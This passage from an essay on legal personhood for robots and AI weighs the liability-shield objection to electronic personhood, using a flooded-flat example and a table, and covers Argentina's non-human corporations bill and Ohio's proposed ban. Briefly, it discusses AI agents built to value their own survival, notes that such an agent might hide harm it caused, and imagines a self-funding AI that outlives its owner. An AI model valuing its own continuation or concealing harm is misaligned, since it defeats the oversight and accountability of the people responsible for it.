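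Wales's argument is stronger against the idea that personhood consists only of society's recognition. He points out that societies easily deny personhood to certain groups, and notes that Gunkel acknowledges this. If recognition alone made someone a person, it would be hard to explain what a slave-owning society got wrong. Wales can say that it failed to recognise people who were already persons. Gunkel, who told the Sentience Institute that those inside the moral circle decide whether to widen it, needs another explanation.

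### Why Gunkel wants to rebuild the categories

Gunkel thinks that the law can create electronic personhood and has done similar things before, but he does not recommend it. In the chapter on artificial persons, he reviews the arguments for and against giving robots a limited legal status and concludes that they end in deadlock. Each side relies on its own assumptions and on forecasts of what would happen if the law changed.

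That is a weak reason for giving up on the question, because forecasts about legal consequences can be tested. A legislature could try a limited status for one kind of robot and compare the results with those of compulsory insurance, and neither side would have to settle what a robot is.

Gunkel thinks robots are neither things nor persons. A robot is "sort of in between the thing and the person", he said in 2022, because people respond to it socially even when they know it is a machine. He also rejects the compromise of giving robots a mixed status like that of Roman slaves. The comparison leaves it unclear how responsibility would be divided between robot and owner, and Smith quotes his warning that it risks "reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism". When Byford asked whether the answer was more categories, Gunkel replied that legal systems were already straining in that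 direction, but that law changes slowly and differs from place to place.

Gunkel traces the division between persons and things to Gaius, but Kurki considers this "most likely a misconception". Gaius divided his textbook into persons, things and actions for teaching purposes, and discussed slaves under both persons and things. The strict division came from Renaissance and later European scholars, and the English philosopher John Austin brought it into English-language law in the nineteenth century. This helps Gunkel in one way, since a younger and more local idea should be easier to replace. But it also suggests that lawyers may not need such a radical change. On Kurki's theory, an entity can already be partly a person and partly a thing, or neither, like a medieval outlaw, who had lost his rights but whom nobody could own.

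Gunkel seemed open to something similar in the notes to the 2021 debate, where he cited the legal scholar Alexis Dyschkant's suggestion that rights and duties lie on a spectrum, so that a bonobo could be a person in some respects without having the vote. The 2023 book is more radical. In its last chapter, Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to argue that people are already treating something in some way when they meet it, and decide afterwards what it is. This reverses the usual order of moral reasoning, in which people must find out what something is before they can know how to treat it. He also points to traditions that do not rank persons above things, such as the Plains Cree idea of kinship among all beings.

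Gunkel presents his alternative, a relational approach, near the end of the book. It takes up 24 of the 184 pages of main text, and he calls the book a starting point. Smith, who admires the book, warns that the final chapter is more a way of clearing aside old assumptions than a solution. The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra had already objected to the relational approach because how people relate to a robot depends partly on what the robot can do. According to Shimizu, Gunkel concedes the point but replies that people cite a robot's properties afterwards, to justify a response they have already made.

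Shimizu thinks Gunkel's approach lacks an account of norms. Gunkel presents it as a description of how people come to treat something as mattering morally, but to say that something has moral status is to say that everyone ought to take it into account. Shimizu imagines someone who would rather save a familiar robot than a stranger. Gunkel can explain where the preference comes from, but it is unclear how he would weigh it against the knowledge that the stranger is conscious and the robot is not. Shimizu suggests treating such an attachment as a demand on that person only, separate from the general demands of moral status.

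That might work in ethics, but it would not be enough for liability law, which needs rules that also bind people with no relationship to the robot. A care robot may break the hip of a visitor who has never encountered it. Her claim for compensation cannot depend on how she or the owner feels about the robot.

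## Who pays when an electronic person does harm: the main objection tested

If a care robot breaks a visitor's hip, she needs a defendant who owes her compensation and can pay it. The main objection to electronic personhood is that the robot would owe her the money but might have none, while the people who built it and profited from it would owe her nothing. The new status would then be a liability shield, letting those who profit from an activity avoid paying for the harm it causes.

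The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed this objection in a 2017 article, and Nathalie Nevejans and Noel Sharkey raised it in the press in 2018. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, even Brensing (2026), who wants a limited form of AI personhood, credits Bryson, Diamantis and Grant with the most forceful version.

### What Bryson, Diamantis and Grant object to

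Bryson, Diamantis and Grant share Gunkel's premise that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person, with whatever rights and duties they chose, without finding out whether it is conscious. They disagree with him about how to apply that premise here, and conclude that the new status would do people more harm than good.

Their main worry is that a legal person can owe a debt that no one can be made to pay. The International Tin Council, an organisation set up by a group of states, ran up large debts in the 1980s while trying to control the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the Council alone.

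Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay what the company owes, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They rarely do this, and they may have no rule for doing it with a new kind of legal person, as the Tin Council's creditors discovered. A robot could be an even harder case, because there may be nobody directing it once it is in use.

Bryson and her co-authors considered giving each robot an account. They pointed out that an account can run out of money, and that the law can deal with a human who cannot pay in other ways, from demanding an apology to prison, but these mean little to a robot.

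The Tin Council is good evidence that a new legal person can leave its creditors without recourse, but this happened because nobody had settled in advance whether the member states would be liable. A legislature creating electronic persons could settle who else would be liable. Bryson and her co-authors concede that very careful planning might make robots accountable, so their objection is strongest against a vague status like the one in paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's resolution.

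Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, replied that they confuse accountability with personhood. He places "accountable agents" between persons and mere things, as agents whose dealings create rights and obligations although they are not legal persons. His example is the Roman slave. A master could give a slave a sum of money to trade with, the *peculium*, and was usually liable for the slave's business debts only up to that sum. Pagallo thinks lawmakers should use experiments, like Japan's special zones for testing robots, to find out whether AI systems need a similar status. His distinction is useful, but it doesn't help the case for electronic persons, because the law has one less reason to create them if it can make a robot's dealings binding without personhood.

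Gunkel considers disputes of this kind deadlocked, but much of the shield objection is arithmetic and doesn't need a forecast.

### A flooded flat

Suppose a home-care robot leaves a bath running and floods the flat below, doing 50,000 euros of damage to the neighbour's floors and furniture. A fund holds 20,000 euros to pay for harm the robot does. Assume that the owner and the manufacturer could each pay 50,000 euros if a court ordered it, and that a fund or an electronic person pays without proof of fault.

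Under ordinary liability there would be no fund. The neighbour would recover 50,000 euros if she could show that the owner was careless or that the robot was defective. Otherwise she would get nothing, unless a rule of strict liability applied.

Options (a) to (e) of paragraph 59 combine insurance, funds and a register, without personhood. With enough cover, the neighbour gets the full 50,000 euros even if nobody was at fault. A duty to buy insurance is not enough to ensure this, because liability insurance normally pays only when the policyholder is liable. The legislature would also have to make the owner strictly liable, or let victims claim from the insurer or the fund regardless of fault.

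Option (c), however, limits the liability of those who contribute to a fund, and members of Parliament did not say what the limit should be. If a legislature set it at the 20,000 euros in this robot's fund, the neighbour would bear the other 30,000 herself, even if the manufacturer had been careless.

Under option (f), the robot owes 50,000 euros and has 20,000. The neighbour can recover the remaining 30,000 only if she can still sue the humans. The table shows how many euros she receives in each case.

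| Arrangement | Human fault or a defect that she can prove | No fault or defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 50,000 | 0 |
| Insurance and fund covering the whole loss | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fund of 20,000, contributors' liability limited to it | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Electronic person with 20,000, humans still liable | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Electronic person with 20,000, humans released | 20,000 | 20,000 |

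Limited liability without personhood leaves the neighbour with the same 30,000 euro shortfall as making the robot an electronic person and releasing its makers from liability. She loses out because the humans are released, which a legislature can do with or without making the robot a person. If the humans stay liable, electronic personhood leaves her no worse off, and when nobody is at fault she is 20,000 euros better off than under ordinary liability.

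But a fund without personhood would pay her the same 20,000. Chesterman (2020) made this point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* about a central fund that pays for harm AI systems cause. He argued that it would work much like compulsory insurance, and that personality would be "a mere formality".

The one difference is that a legal limit cancels the remaining 30,000 euros, whereas the electronic person still owes it and could pay out of later earnings. This difference matters only if the robot earns its own money, as Mady Delvaux imagined in her 2016 draft. In practice the owner would probably decide whether customers paid her or the robot, and she could retire a robot in debt and buy another.

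### Why the shield would tempt people

Bryson and her co-authors expected people to exploit the new status by giving robots the work most likely to end in a lawsuit. Chesterman agrees that it would create an incentive to move risk onto electronic persons. Companies already shift risk in this way, since their investors can normally lose only what they put in. Lawmakers accept this because it encourages investment, and they require a warning such as "Ltd" in the company's name. A supplier who sees the warning can ask for payment in advance, but it is no use to the neighbour downstairs, who never chose to deal with the robot.

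A limit also changes how much care a manufacturer takes. Suppose the flood has a one in a hundred chance of happening over the robot's lifetime, and a 300-euro sensor would prevent it. A manufacturer liable for the whole loss faces an expected cost of 500 euros, so it fits the sensor. If it can lose no more than 20,000 euros, its expected cost falls to 200 euros, and the manufacturer saves money by leaving the sensor out.

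Punishing the robot would not restore the manufacturer's incentive to prevent harm. Chesterman notes that a fine would influence an AI system only if it were programmed to seek economic gain. The manufacturer does that programming, and if it isn't liable, it has little reason to make its robots respond to fines. Authorities can already recall a dangerous product or withdraw a licence without making the product a person.

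### When the robot injures someone

If the 50,000 euros is compensation for the visitor's broken hip, a law that followed paragraph 52 of the resolution could not cap her claim at 20,000 euros merely because a robot hurt her. Such a law therefore could not limit liability to the money in the fund.

Paragraph 52 gives less protection against an electronic person. The visitor could claim the full 50,000 euros from a robot with 20,000, but she would still be 30,000 euros short, even though no law had reduced her damages. She could argue that releasing the humans from liability restricts what she can recover, which members wanted to prevent, but the paragraph names nobody who must pay instead. For injuries, then, Bryson and her co-authors have a stronger case against personhood in particular, because a robot with too little money can leave a victim short even when the law sets no limit on damages.

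Paragraph 56 would have closed this route by keeping responsibility with a human, but perhaps only for the time being. The insurance and supplementary fund that members requested in the annex are a more dependable protection. If they covered serious injuries in full, the visitor would not have to rely on the robot's savings. The shield objection therefore applies much more to option (f) on its own than to the package that members requested.

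### The AI that outlives its owner

The table assumes that there are humans to release. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers a case with none, in which an AI system earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then does harm. The paper, most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can take apart and adjust. An AI system could be sued and sanctioned without having a vote, and without anyone deciding that it is conscious. It would need a fixed legal "address", such as an entry in a register, so that courts could find it.

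Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and, if nobody comes to defend it, sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues use this as their model and suggest that a court could seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

Alexander and colleagues instead read the maritime cases as giving courts authority over property whose owners are absent or unknown, without making the ship a person. The United States brought such a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828. If they are right, a court could take the AI system's money without the system being a legal person. The system would also normally have an owner, because the dead owner's heirs, or the state if there are none, would inherit both the software and its earnings.

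The comparison is also weak in practice, because a ship usually sells for a good deal at auction, while a program that anyone can copy may be worth nothing. Brensing quotes Hadfield and Koh, who say that suing AI agents in their own name would require rules under which the agents hold assets that a court can seize. Leibo and colleagues could put such a requirement in the bundle. To keep the liability shield from returning, they would also need a rule for people who release a self-funding system to avoid being sued.

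Alexander and colleagues instead propose legal identity for some future AI systems. This is recognition as a non-fictional person, the status that human beings have, and under international law it brings rights such as due process and freedom from slavery. They mainly want to keep the law coherent, for example if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

Freeing an AI system from slavery would do little for the neighbour with the flooded flat. Nobody could own the system, so she could no longer sue anyone as its owner, and the system, like a human defendant, might not have enough money to pay her.

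### A company around the machine

Brensing replies that Bryson and her co-authors assume personhood would replace human accountability, whereas he wants to add personhood to human accountability. Each advanced AI system would act through an operating company, owned by a holding company that a human controls. The holding company would keep "formal liability", a veto and the power to shut the system down. He is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

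The design would help victims, who would know whom to sue without tracing the harm through developers, data suppliers and operators. It is less convincing as a way to get them paid. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, and Brensing relies partly on courts piercing the veil, a remedy that Bryson and her co-authors consider too rare to depend on. If the operating company had 20,000 euros, the neighbour would need a guarantee from the holding company for the other 30,000. The holding company could also run out of money, and the person who controls it would usually not be personally liable.

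### Milei's non-human corporations

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that proposes something close to this. It would replace the country's 1972 company law and add a category that President Javier Milei calls the non-human corporation. AI agents or robots would run such a company, and human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", Milei wrote in an article quoted by Futurism. The legal person would be the company, not the AI system running it.

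The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that AI systems, unlike executives, cannot go to prison. Milei wrote in reply, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, that courts already punish companies by taking their money or dissolving them. He argued that these threats could also deter an AI agent if it "values its own survival, continuity, or resources", and that legal recognition would make businesses run by AI easier to regulate.

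That condition matters a great deal, because somebody would have to build the agent to value its own survival, and such an agent might also try to hide the harm it had done. Milei's reply is also about deterrence, and dissolving a company that has 20,000 euros would not compensate the neighbour for the other 30,000.

The bill keeps more humans liable than Milei's description suggests. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous type of company needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Directors who configure or supervise an AI system remain responsible for what it does. But if the promoter's liability covers only the founding period, it will not help someone whose flat floods two years later.

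That type of company is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs itself through software on a blockchain. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes a California federal court's ruling that a DAO could count as a general partnership, which took away its members' limited liability. The Argentine government sees the ruling as a reason to reform the law, but it helps victims by letting them claim from the members personally. Victims would lose that claim if a new legal form restored the members' limited liability, which is the exchange that Bryson and her co-authors warned about.

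The bill had stalled by the middle of the year. Debate in a Senate committee resumed in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026), and company lawyers and technology entrepreneurs gave evidence (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*). In late September, Milei promised AI companies "limited liability" on a visit to New York (El Mostrador, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, 2026). Another bill, in the Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies, but it adds provisions on human responsibility, identifying real owners and protecting third parties.

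### Ohio's proposed ban

Some American legislators want to rule out AI personhood altogether. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. In Ohio, Representative Thad Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in 2025, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. According to Strohacker (2025), *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, they also could not marry, hold a leadership position in a business, own property or bear liability. The bill would make users of AI systems liable instead. Its definition of AI includes any machine that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving.

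A House committee held hearings on 21 October and 4 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. The bill was still in committee in April 2026 and will lapse unless it passes before the legislative session closes at the end of December.

Under a ban like this, neither the neighbour nor the visitor would have to claim against an electronic person with no money, and a robot could not run a company of the kind Milei wants. But the ban would not by itself guarantee compensation. A user may have no money or insurance, and a later legislature could still limit what manufacturers owe, as option (c) would have allowed.

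Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, also thinks legal systems should not make AI systems persons at present, but he focuses more on the money. He recommends making software traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security for harm AI might do. Financial security would help the neighbour most, provided it covered all 50,000 euros.
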